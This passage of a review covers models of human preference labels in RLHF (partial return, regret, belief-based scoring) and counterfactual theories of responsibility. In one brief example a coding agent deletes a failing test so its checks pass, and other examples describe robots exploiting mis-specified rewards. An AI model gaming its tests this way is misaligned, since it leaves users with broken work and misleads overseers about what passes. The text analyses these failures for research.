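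The researchers then measured how well each formula predicted labels they had held back from fitting, using the penalty described earlier, where lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57.

Regret is only slightly better than partial return at predicting any single label, but the gap is larger relative to guessing. Partial return's penalty of 0.62 is what a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of 54%, and regret's 0.57 corresponds to 57%. Regret improves on guessing by 0.12, about two-thirds more than partial return's improvement of 0.07. Even a perfect model couldn't reach 0, because people could also answer that two clips were equally good, and neither formula can do better than 0.69 on those pairs.

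The formulas differed more in how many labels they needed. The researchers split the data into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each, and checked how the van would drive. With about 180 labels or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal driving, defined as performance at least 90% of the way from random to perfect. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often.

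The researchers also collected part of the data only to improve partial return's results, and without that part, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random. However, the study used a single small map with no randomness, and participants knew exactly what everything was worth. Labelers who have to work out for themselves what matters might judge differently.

Regret is also harder to compute. To calculate the regret of a clip, the algorithm needs the best policy, which depends on the reward function it is still learning. Knox and colleagues therefore prepared a collection of policies in advance and recorded how many coins, roadblocks, sheep and so on each policy would be expected to meet from each square. For any candidate reward function, the algorithm can then quickly calculate what each policy would earn and use roughly the best total. This works on a small grid,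 but it's hard to choose a good collection of policies for a complex task.

### Can people recognize the best action?

The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true for labelers with less expertise. For example, someone who has never played chess can't identify the move that lost a game, even though they can see who won.

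They designed their grid so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares, and regret still predicted the labels better than partial return. But a labeler who only checked whether the van was getting closer to the destination would often give the same answers, so this result doesn't show that people were imagining the best route. In a later study, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's regret on the screen, and people's labels moved closer to the regret model. Their unaided judgments must therefore not have fully matched it.

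*SP3O* objects that people can't meaningfully estimate regret if they don't know the best policy. It assumes instead that the labeler imagines the agent continuing to behave as it does now. The score is the rewards in the clip plus what the agent's current policy would earn afterward. An agent moving toward its goal still scores better than one moving away, and the labeler doesn't have to know how a perfect agent would behave.

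The objection is weaker when both clips start in the same place, because the value of the starting point cancels out and the labeler only has to judge which clip left the agent better off. To judge that, the labeler still has to imagine what comes next, and Dandekar and colleagues argue that labelers who doubt the agent's ability may imagine something much worse than perfect driving.

When the clips start in different places, which one people prefer can depend on whether they take the starting point into account. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies a score called the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value the labeler expects from the end point. It leaves out the value of the start. Suppose one robot is close to its destination, in a position worth 20 points, and makes a mistake that loses 2. Another is at the fork, in a position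 worth 6 points, and makes no mistakes. The second robot has less regret, so under the regret model people choose it 88% of the time. Under the bootstrapped return, they choose the first robot almost every time, because it scores 18 and the second scores 6. People would presumably choose the second robot if they wanted to know which drove better, but they might choose the first if they were waiting for a parcel.

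Marklund and Van Roy also show that it can be risky to assume that labelers judge by regret. If they instead judge by partial return and the algorithm assumes they add up advantages, the learned reward can conflict with what they want. An algorithm that assumes the bootstrapped return avoids this, because partial return is the case where the labeler expects no further reward after the clip.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip. The evidence is much weaker on whether they compare the agent's action with the best possible one or use another standard that usually leads to the same judgment.

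### Learning from regret without a reward function

Since 2022, much of the work on regret has been about making it practical. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to avoid computing the best policy over and over. They assume that the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. Under this assumption, the advantage of an action has a simple relationship to how often the best policy takes it:

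A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Here π*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy takes action a in situation s, and α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose α is 1 and the robot takes the ridge track 88% of the time and the street 12% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.13 and −2.13, which differ by 2, as do the regrets of the two routes.

The algorithm can therefore skip the reward function and the reinforcement learning. It adds up the log-probabilities of the actions in each segment, compares the two sums using the logistic rule, and adjusts the policy until the predictions match the labels. This makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones.

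Hejna and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. When the robot had direct readings of its surroundings and each segment appeared in only one comparison, their method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. When the robot learned from images, their method trained 1.6 times as fast as one that learns a reward function first, with less than a quarter as many parameters. But a program generated the labels according to regret, so these results don't show how people judge.

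Hejna and colleagues also tested the method with small sets of human labels on simulated walking and hopping robots. It scored far higher than two alternatives on one dataset, about the same as the better alternative on another, and well below both on a third (48 against 72 and 77). They suspect that the labels in the third dataset didn't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

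Later methods build on this one. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from it and repeats the criticism that summed rewards describe human preferences poorly. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that contrastive preference learning treats every segment as if a perfect agent had produced it. If an agent does badly because it drives badly, the algorithm may conclude that the route was bad. They keep the best policy as the standard but also use the policy that actually produced the segment, so the regret of an action becomes

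V*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

where π is the policy that was driving. With the driver that sometimes slips, the street has a regret of 6 − 4 = 2 as before, but the ridge track now has a regret of 6 − 2 = 4. The preference flips to the street. To use this formula, developers have to record which policy produced each segment.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models that reason in steps. They cite Kahneman and Miller, as well as Byrne, to argue that people judge an unfinished line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what else the model could have tried. They also claim that people compare what happened with the best alternative. This is a stronger claim, because the alternative that comes to mind most easily may be far from the best one.

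In their math experiments, Kim and colleagues trained two small language models on about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Their method beat direct preference optimization, a widely used method that also skips the reward function, in eight of ten comparisons. But on the larger model, the main version of their method scored lower on all five benchmarks than Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which instead assumes that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

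Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and added labels preferring the complete versions. With 30,000 of these pairs, the smaller model's score on a set of grade-school problems rose from 73% to 78% under direct preference optimization but stayed at about 80% under the regret method. They take this to mean that the regret method already treats an unfinished solution as worse. The labels in the main math experiments were based on correctness, so those experiments show that regret can be useful in training but not that it describes how people judge.

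### Mistaking advantage for reward

If partial return describes people poorly, it's odd that training with it has worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. An algorithm that assumes partial return looks for numbers whose sum over each segment predicts the labels. If people judge by regret, the numbers that fit are the advantages of the actions. The developers then train the agent on these numbers, believing they are rewards.

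For the delivery robot, the true rewards are −1 for the street and −3 for the ridge track. With labels based on regret, the algorithm would instead learn roughly −2 for the street and 0 for the ridge track. These values are wrong as rewards, since the ridge track's true reward is lower than the street's, but they still lead the robot to the right choice.

Using advantages as rewards works in general if the advantages are exact. The best action in any situation has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. An agent that adds up advantages therefore gets a total of at most 0, which it reaches by always taking the best action. It may learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because it finds out at each step whether it made a mistake. In experiments with simulated labels, Knox and colleagues found that agents did learn faster this way.

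But algorithms only learn approximate advantages, and labels can't show whether these are all slightly too high or too low. If the best action earns 0.1 instead of 0 at every step, an agent can collect points forever by driving in circles. If it earns −0.1, the agent has a reason to end the task as soon as possible, even if it should keep going.

To test this, the researchers compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether an agent could gain points by going in a loop and whether the best policy would end the task. They recommend adding segments that continue after the task is over, with a reward of 0 for every extra step. This brought the numbers for the best actions closer to 0 but didn't fully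 solve the problem.

A robot trained on advantages can also choose badly when the world changes. Suppose a landslide beyond the ridge track reduces the value of the track's far end from 9 to 3. A robot that had the true rewards and the new map could calculate that the street is now better, with 4 points to the ridge's 0. A robot trained on the old advantages would still assign 0 to the ridge and −2 to the street, and would keep taking the ridge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the bootstrapped return to model labelers who count rewards they expect later. If an algorithm doesn't account for that expectation, it may treat a place as valuable in itself when the labeler only liked where it led.

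The success of systems trained with partial return is weak evidence that people judge by partial return, because in many cases the same training would have worked if people had been judging by regret.

### Single replies and long tasks

Chatbot training usually fits the special case in which the two formulas agree, because both replies answer the same prompt and the task ends with the reply. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimization is contrastive preference learning applied to single-step segments with the same start.

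The computer code is the same under both formulas, but the learned numbers have different meanings, which matters once a conversation has several turns. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Under partial return, labels on single replies give no information about this factor, and in practice developers have effectively set it to 0, as if nothing after the reply mattered. Knox and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify for a chatbot that holds conversations. If the learned numbers are advantages, the labeler has already taken the later turns into account, and the chatbot can simply choose the reply with the highest number.

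When a user asks for help with a contract, one candidate reply might ask which country's law applies. That question gives the user nothing useful yet. A labeler who prefers it is thinking about the better answer that should follow, so regret can explain the preference but immediate reward can't.

The formulas again give different results when labelers compare segments of a longer task. For example, a coding agent might earn reward when a program passes its tests, and a clip might end just after the agent deletes a failing test. The clip has a high partial return because the remaining tests pass. It also has a high regret because the agent has left a fault in the program and removed the test that revealed it. Whether the label reflects this regret depends on the labeler noticing the deletion and knowing what the agent should have done instead.

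Developers may have few such labels so far. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, comparisons of multi-turn interactions are not yet widely used to train language models.

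## Comparison with what the agent is believed able to do

A labeler who has watched the delivery robot clip the curb twice probably won't imagine it driving perfectly when it turns onto the ridge track. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge an agent's action by what they think that agent will be able to do afterward. Their model keeps the form of the regret formula but replaces the optimal policy with the policy people expect the agent to follow.

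### An imagined driver in place of a perfect one

The belief-based model replaces the best possible policy with the policy that the labeler imagines, which we can call B:

score of a segment = sum over its steps of [Q^B(s, a) − V^B(s)]

V^B(s) is the total reward the labeler expects from situation s with the imagined agent in control. Q^B(s, a) is the total they expect if the agent first takes action a and then behaves as imagined. The scores of the two segments go into the logistic rule as before. If the labeler imagines a perfect agent, the score is the negative of the regret.

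At the fork, the street scores −1 + 5 = 4 whoever is driving. The ridge track's score depends on how much the labeler thinks the robot will earn from the far end. The table omits V^B(fork) because both clips start at the fork, so it cancels.

| The labeler imagines | Far end of the ridge | Ridge track's score | Chance of preferring the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver that sometimes slips | 5 | 2 | 88% |
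| A driver halfway between the two | 7 | 4 | 50% |
| A perfect driver | 9 | 6 | 12% |

All three labelers want the same thing from the robot and see the same clips. They disagree only about how well it drives.

Partial return also gives the street an 88% chance. So a labeler who picks the street may have ignored the future, or may have thought about it carefully and expected the robot to slip. One label isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, so an experimenter has to change the labeler's opinion of the robot and see whether the label changes.

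Unlike the regret model, the belief-based model allows for actions that are better than the labeler expected, which can easily happen when the labeler believes the robot is clumsy.

### Feedback to a virtual dog

Researchers had evidence that people's expectations affect their feedback well before anyone included those expectations in a preference model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path.

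Each participant watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 (scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved as described in the first two runs. In the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of that run.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
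| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement for their dog and to punish it otherwise. A comparison with the best possible path can't explain this, because the step was equally far from the best path in all three groups.

But a comparison with the dog's usual behavior doesn't fully explain the ratings either. An alright dog that took the detour was doing what it always did, so its advantage over its own policy was zero, and participants should have left the slider near the middle. Instead they gave it the lowest average rating of the three, although that rating didn't differ reliably from the good dog's. Perhaps they thought an alright dog was able to find the shorter path, even though it hadn't done so yet. They may also have been using punishment to push the dog to improve, in which case the ratings only partly reflected their judgment of what it did.

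Participants in the dog study rated single steps. The baseline matters a lot for such ratings, but it cancels out when people compare two clips with the same starting point. So the study shows that people take an agent's record into account, but it doesn't directly test the table's predictions for the delivery robot.

During training, praise should therefore fade as an agent improves. An action that was once a welcome surprise becomes normal, and its advantage over the agent's current policy shrinks to zero. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed measure of quality could then lower its estimate of the action's value and unlearn it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats feedback as a measure of advantage instead, and used it to teach five behaviors to a small wheeled robot.

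### Showing labelers a safe or an unsafe driver

Dandekar and colleagues tested their model by changing people's opinion of a driver. They recruited 259 people and assigned each to watch a video of safe driving, one of unsafe driving, or no video. The participants then gave preferences in a driving task. The analysis covers 46 people in each group.

The preferences of the safe-video and unsafe-video groups differed (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). Cliff's delta is the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, minus the chance that they score lower. If there are no ties, 0.31 means that the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score about two times in three. That is a noticeable shift for a short video, though the two groups still overlap a lot.

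Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. This isn't strong evidence against the model, because the no-video group could have been midway between the other two. With 46 people per group, a rough calculation suggests that a difference half as large as the one between the video groups would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. The study also doesn't show whether labelers in ordinary RLHF projects, who usually see no such video, start out imagining a perfect driver, a poor one or something in between.

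A more serious concern is that the analysis used only high-confidence answers. A reasonable argument for this is that people who are unsure may be close to guessing, and their answers could hide a real effect. Developers also drop some uncertain labels, as Christiano and colleagues did with pairs that contractors couldn't compare.

People rated their confidence after watching the video, so the video may have affected which answers were kept. Suppose each group has 100 people, and half of each group prefers a short, risky road whichever video they watched. The safe video makes people who prefer the short road more confident, so 40 of those 50 are highly confident, compared with 20 of the 50 who prefer the long road. Among the highly confident answers, 67% favor the short road. If the unsafe video has the opposite effect, the figure in that group is 33%, even though neither video changed which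 road anyone prefers.

In that case the video would still have affected people's beliefs, and a developer who trains only on confident labels would still get different labels from the two groups. But we couldn't conclude that people had switched from one clip to the other. The study is decent evidence that an impression of the driver can affect the labels that remain after filtering, but weaker evidence about what the average labeler prefers.

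### What labelers should believe

If beliefs affect labels, some beliefs will produce better training data than others. Dandekar and colleagues compare the labeler's belief with an ideal one, which is roughly that the agent will do as well as it really can. If a robot will always make occasional driving mistakes, a labeler who expects perfect driving is too optimistic, and one who expects constant crashes is too pessimistic.

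A wrong belief does no harm if it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. It matters when the labeler prefers one action and the ideal belief favors another, which is an agent-labeler disagreement. Its size, δ, is how many points the labeler's preferred action gives up according to the ideal belief. Dandekar and colleagues prove that the trained agent's total loss is at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 10 points.

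A small example reaches this limit. The robot is at its depot with a parcel, and the trip is worth 10 points given how well it actually drives. The labeler thinks it would crash on the way, so prefers clips in which it stays at the depot. Each step of delay reduces the value of the trip by 10%. Under the ideal belief, leaving now is worth 10 points and waiting one step before leaving is worth 9, so δ is only 1. But the robot learns to wait at every step, so it never leaves and loses all 10 points.

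One way to prove the bound is to imagine an ideal driver who takes over from the trained robot at some point:

1. If the trained robot chooses the first action and the ideal driver does the rest, the loss is at most δ.
2. If the trained robot also chooses the second action, this adds at most δ again, discounted by one step, or γδ.
3. A third action adds at most γ²δ, and so on. The sum δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) is δ/(1 − γ).

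In each comparison, the ideal driver is in control after the disputed action, so the argument depends only on the ideal driver's values, which are what δ measures. The last step of the published proof instead uses δ to limit differences in the *trained* agent's values, which doesn't follow from the definition of δ. At the depot, if the trained robot waits now, it will wait forever, so by its own values leaving is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0, a difference of ten times δ. The published step requires the two sets of values to be close, and here they aren't. The takeover argument gives the same bound without that assumption, so the result still holds even though the published proof is flawed.

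The bound holds only under demanding conditions. The labels must be free of random errors, although Dandekar and colleagues derive one version for noisy labels and another for several disagreements. Training must produce an agent that takes the actions the labels favor. The value of δ must also cover every situation the trained agent might get into, including ones an ideal driver would avoid. If the robot's wheels slip, the slip has to count as part of the environment, because otherwise the robot might fail to carry out the favored action and lose more than δ in a single step.

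Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, a disagreement of 1 point allows a loss of 100 points. In the depot example, the bound was 10 points and the whole trip was worth 10, so it ruled out nothing. The bound is more useful for explaining how a small disagreement can grow when the agent repeatedly meets the same situation.

Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid, in which the agents' actions were noisy to different degrees and simulated labelers assumed different amounts of noise. The agents did best when the labeler assumed the right amount, except at a noise level of 0.1. At that level, they scored 1.47 when the labeler assumed the right amount and 3.11 when the labeler assumed a perfect agent.

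The theorem can't explain this exception. A labeler with the ideal belief has no disagreements, so δ is 0 and no other belief should do better. The training may have fallen short of the theorem's assumptions, the result may have been partly luck, or a labeler who assumes perfection may give clearer labels when the agent is already nearly perfect. The simulation supports the claim that assuming perfection is often a mistake, but not the stronger claim that accurate beliefs always train better agents. It also provides no evidence about how people judge, because the simulated labelers followed the belief-based formula by design.

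### Beliefs about an agent that is still learning

A labeler's correct judgment of what the robot can do can become wrong as the robot learns. Suppose the robot slips on the ridge track now but could learn not to. Labels that favor the street are sensible given its current driving, but if the robot learns from them to avoid the ridge, it may never get the practice that would make the ridge track worth taking.

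*SP3O* ties the labeler's forecast to the agent's current policy and collects new labels as that policy changes. The forecast can be inexact as long as its error stays within some limit. It also matters less for longer clips, because it applies at the end of the clip and the algorithm discounts it accordingly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a forecast that is 1 point too high raises the score of a two-step clip by 0.9 points, but that of a 20-step clip by only about 0.14. In the experiments, however, both very short and very long clips could make training worse.

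New labels keep the labeler's belief up to date, but they don't fully solve the problem of the ridge. The robot would have to start choosing the ridge track and driving well on it at the same time. As long as it drives badly there, the labeler will always pick the street, and the robot has little chance to improve on the ridge while it takes the street. It could keep earning the street's 4 points when it might have earned 6. MacGlashan and colleagues prove only that their own method reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, and always taking the street could be one.

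### Separating what people want from what they expect

Another approach is to accept that labelers will have mistaken beliefs and try to filter them out. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* does this with the bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value the labeler expects from the end point onward. That expected value can be inaccurate, and it can reflect beliefs about how the agent will behave, how the world works, or both. This score and the belief-based one make the same predictions if they use the same beliefs, nothing in the clips depends on chance, and both clips start in the same place. For the labeler who expects slips, the street again scores 4 and the ridge track 2.

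Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point for each step. In clip A it takes one step left, away from the treasure, and in clip B it takes two steps toward the treasure. A has the higher partial return because it has fewer steps, but most people would prefer B. Someone who also wants the robot to reach the treasure could sensibly prefer A if they think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right.

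An algorithm given only the labels can separate the rewards from the values the labeler expects, because a place affects a clip's score differently depending on where it comes in the clip. A place the robot passes through adds its reward, while the place where the clip ends adds the value the labeler expects from there onward. By comparing many clips that pass through a place with many that end there, the algorithm can learn both numbers. It can then discard the expected values and use the rewards to plan the robot's route with a correct map.

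Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express what the person wants over the long run. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The proof also requires a technical condition, that the starting point can't affect the imagined future forever. This rules out some natural beliefs, such as that the robot will either deliver its parcel and park for good or fall off the ridge and stay at the bottom. In some cases, adding fictitious situations to the model gets around the condition.

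They tested the idea with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other thought it could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, which made every corner look close to the goal. Their choices differed, but the algorithm recovered the same rewards from each person's labels.

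After about 15,000 comparisons, the algorithm's typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many labels as Knox and colleagues collected from people, for a grid with a quarter as many squares. The comparison is a little unfair, since the algorithm had to learn a separate reward and value for every square, and the researchers had made the task harder by removing pairs of clips that ended in the same place. When they let the clips end in the same place, the expected values canceled out and learning was faster. Learning was slower when expectations about the future were large compared with the rewards in the clip, which is likely in long tasks, where most of the reward comes later.

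The algorithm also learned from one person at a time, so the simulation doesn't test how well the method would work for a company that pools labels from hundreds of people. The company would be fitting one set of expectations to people whose expectations differ.

### When a mistaken belief does damage

Whether a labeler's mistake matters depends partly on what it is about. Marklund and Van Roy prove that advantages measured against any policy, even a bad one, rank policies in the same order as the true rewards, as long as the labeler has the map right. So a labeler can badly underestimate what the robot can do without necessarily ruining its training.

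At the fork, a labeler who expects slips scores the street 2 points higher than the ridge track. Suppose the same labeler later sees clips of the robot driving perfectly from the far end of the ridge. They expected 5 points from there and the robot is on course for 9, so they score its driving 4 points above expectations. If an algorithm learns these scores accurately and adds them up over the trip, the ridge track with good driving beats the street by 2 points, which is the correct difference. If the robot can't stop slipping, it never earns the extra 4 points and correctly stays on the street.

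The underestimate causes harm when the robot takes the action with the best score at each point without planning ahead, as it did at the depot. Contrastive preference learning, which fits the policy directly to the labels, has no planning step that could correct the labeler's underestimate. Planning ahead only partly solves the problem, because it requires labels on the later stretches of the trip and fairly exact numbers.

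Mistakes about the map are harder to fix. If people judge by advantage and wrongly think the grid wraps around, the algorithm learns that moving left from the left-hand edge is an excellent action. A robot trained on this will keep driving into the wall. Assuming that people judge by the bootstrapped return doesn't help, because the score for each action already includes the mistake. The method can separate goals from beliefs only if people's choices follow the bootstrapped return or its special case, the partial return.

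The opposite error is to assume partial return when people are counting what they expect later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a three-stage task to show how serious this error can be. Suppose a robot waits an average of 100 steps for a parcel, spends one step at a loading bay and loses 1 point there, then earns 20 points for the delivery and goes back to waiting. Each round takes about 102 steps and earns a net 19 points, or about 0.19 points per step.

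Labelers like to see the robot at the loading bay because a delivery comes next. Suppose the algorithm treats this approval as a reward and gives the bay 1 point instead of −1, an error only a tenth the size of the reward for a delivery. A robot that stays in the bay forever then collects 1 point per step, while one that makes deliveries collects only 21 points every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. So the robot stays in the bay and actually loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result.

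This depends on two features of the task. The robot can't make deliveries often, and nothing stops it from staying at the loading bay. In a task where each stage moved the robot on automatically, the same error might do no harm. But the labelers in this example fully understood the task, including that the bay was useful only because of the delivery. The damage came from an algorithm that couldn't represent that.

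There is little direct evidence on whether people's choices follow the bootstrapped return. Knox and colleagues briefly explored a version in an appendix, using the values of a perfect agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied a similar score, the change in expected return, which subtracts the value of the starting point and assumes that the labeler knows how the environment works. They left the bootstrapped return to future work. Their preference data pairs clips that start in the same place, so for a labeler with correct beliefs the two scores always favor the same clip. An experimenter would need pairs that start in different places to distinguish the two scores. The experimenter would also have to give some labelers a wrong map to test whether an algorithm can filter out real people's mistakes, and no published study seems to have done so.

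## Blame as an answer to "what if it had acted differently?"

A labeler who compares two short clips has to imagine how each one would have continued. After an accident, people already know the outcome, so they imagine the same event with one thing changed. They might ask whether the pedestrian would still have been hurt if the robot had taken the street. Researchers who study counterfactual simulation think people judge responsibility largely by answering questions like this.

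The simplest version of this question is the "but-for" test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when there are more causes than were necessary to produce the outcome. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, removing any one vote would not change the result, so under the test no vote caused the win.

### Degree of responsibility

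The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before one vote mattered. An action's degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that action. If the action isn't a cause, its degree is 0.

In a 6–5 vote, any voter on the winning side could have changed the result alone, so N is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides before one more switch mattered, so N is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, since all six winning voters in the 6–5 vote have a degree of 1.

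Chockler and Halpern distinguish the degree of responsibility from the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent could expect from what it believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Deciding which beliefs should count can be hard. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 given those beliefs, but it could be high given what the doctor should have known.

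This is narrower than moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the other actions an agent could have taken. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds that the definitions ignore how good or bad the outcomes are.

The measure also gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same degree as each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern suggested that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, might handle this better. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value to groups of agents in settings involving chance. It adds the agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each action raises the probability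 of the outcome. Each of the 100 winning voters would then get 1/100.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what everyone else did.

These measures can give different results even in simple cases. Suppose a delivery robot and its remote operator each control a brake, and neither brakes before a collision.

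| | Either brake would have been enough | Both brakes were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Could have guaranteed prevention | Both | Neither |

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility, but only qualitatively. So people may assign an agent less responsibility when more would have had to change for its action to make a difference, without following the exact fractions the measure gives.

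### Simulating billiard balls

Anyone can count how many votes would have had to change in an election, but people have to guess what would have happened in a collision. The counterfactual simulation model, set out in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021), describes how they might do this.

Suppose billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, people take in what happened, then imagine where B would have gone if A had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. Because people can't be sure of B's path, a model of this process runs the simulation many times with small random errors. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that A caused B to go through.

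*Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) reviews an experiment in which one group judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 clips, the two groups' average answers had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some clips showed the same collision but differed in what would have happened without it. For example, A knocked B away from the gate in two clips, but in one of them B would have been blocked anyway. People said A had prevented B from going through in the clip where the way was clear, but not in the other. A theory based only on the forces in the collision would predict the same answer for both clips.

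People also seem to run these simulations without being asked. When researchers asked whether A had caused the outcome, about a quarter of participants' rapid eye movements before the collision landed near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8% when researchers asked only about where B ended up.

But people also care about how a cause contributed. In one clip, ball A hits a stationary ball, B, which knocks a third ball, E, through the gate. E would have gone through even without B, but people still gave B a fairly high rating. The model therefore also tests whether a slight nudge to the cause would have changed the details of the outcome. Some participants relied more on this test, and others more on whether the outcome would have happened at all.

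The model still has trouble when one ball knocks E through the gate just before another would have done the same. People give the first ball the highest possible rating even though E would have gone through without it.

### From balls to agents

When the cause is an agent, it is less obvious what to change. People could imagine that a robot wasn't there, took another route, had a different goal, or was replaced by a more careful robot. Gerstenberg lists the choice among these alternatives as an open question.

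In *That was close!*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2022) tested the simplest case, a choice between two paths. A player had ten steps to reach a star by a red or a blue path. The paths looked equally good at the start, but most had a door that could open or close at random. In one set of clips, the player took the red path and lost because its door never opened. The blue door also stayed shut in one version, opened just in time in another, and opened early in a third.

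People said the player had lost because of the path it took when the other path would have worked. Their average causal ratings correlated at 0.96 with another group's answers about whether the player would have won on the other path. The correlation with predictions made before seeing what the doors did was only 0.21, partly because of the design: nobody could predict the doors, and most predictions were close to 50%.

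This differs from regret in the preference models, which depends on what the agent could expect when it acted. If a robot takes the route it could expect to be best and a tree falls in front of it, its regret is 0, but the counterfactual simulation model gives its choice a high causal rating if the other route was clear. These results don't count against regret as a model of preference labels, because someone can say "it lost because it took the red path" without meaning that red was a bad choice.

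A simpler formula, based on whether the player won and which doors were open at the end, also fit the causal ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.90. Its typical error was smaller than that of the counterfactual answers (12 points versus 16 on a 100-point scale), but it had seven adjustable numbers and they had none. It also couldn't distinguish a door that opened early from one that opened too late.

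In *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* (2023), the same three researchers added a second player. A red player tried to reach a star within ten steps while a blue player pushed or pulled boxes to help or hinder it. In the first experiment, ratings of the blue player's responsibility correlated at 0.82 with judgments of whether the red player would have succeeded alone, and at 0.84 with judgments of what the blue player intended. Combining the two judgments raised the correlation to 0.94.

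In one example, the blue player pushed a box into the red player's way when another box was already blocking the star. The red player would have failed anyway, but people still held the blue player highly responsible because it had clearly meant to hinder the red player.

In a second experiment, the researchers predicted the red player's responsibility by assuming that it fell as the blue player's responsibility rose. These predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with people's ratings. Gerstenberg and two other researchers later made a similar assumption about an AI driver.

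### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, explain why intentions matter so much. In their path model, people work through a series of questions, and the answer about intention decides which questions come next:

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons, and do they justify the act?
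5. If not, should the agent have prevented it, and could it have?

People don't always go through every step. If they hear about a school shooting, for example, they already know that someone did it intentionally and without justification.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. If people think it did it on purpose, they will want to know why, and will blame it less if it was swerving to avoid a child. If they think it was an accident, they will ask whether the robot had a duty to watch for pedestrians and whether it could have seen this one in time.

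Imagined alternatives matter most when harm is unintentional, because people have to think of what else the agent could have done to decide whether it could have prevented the harm. In one study that Malle and colleagues review, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the story drew attention to a precaution, putting on seat belts. For intentional harm, the agent's reasons can matter more than whether a different action would have changed the outcome.

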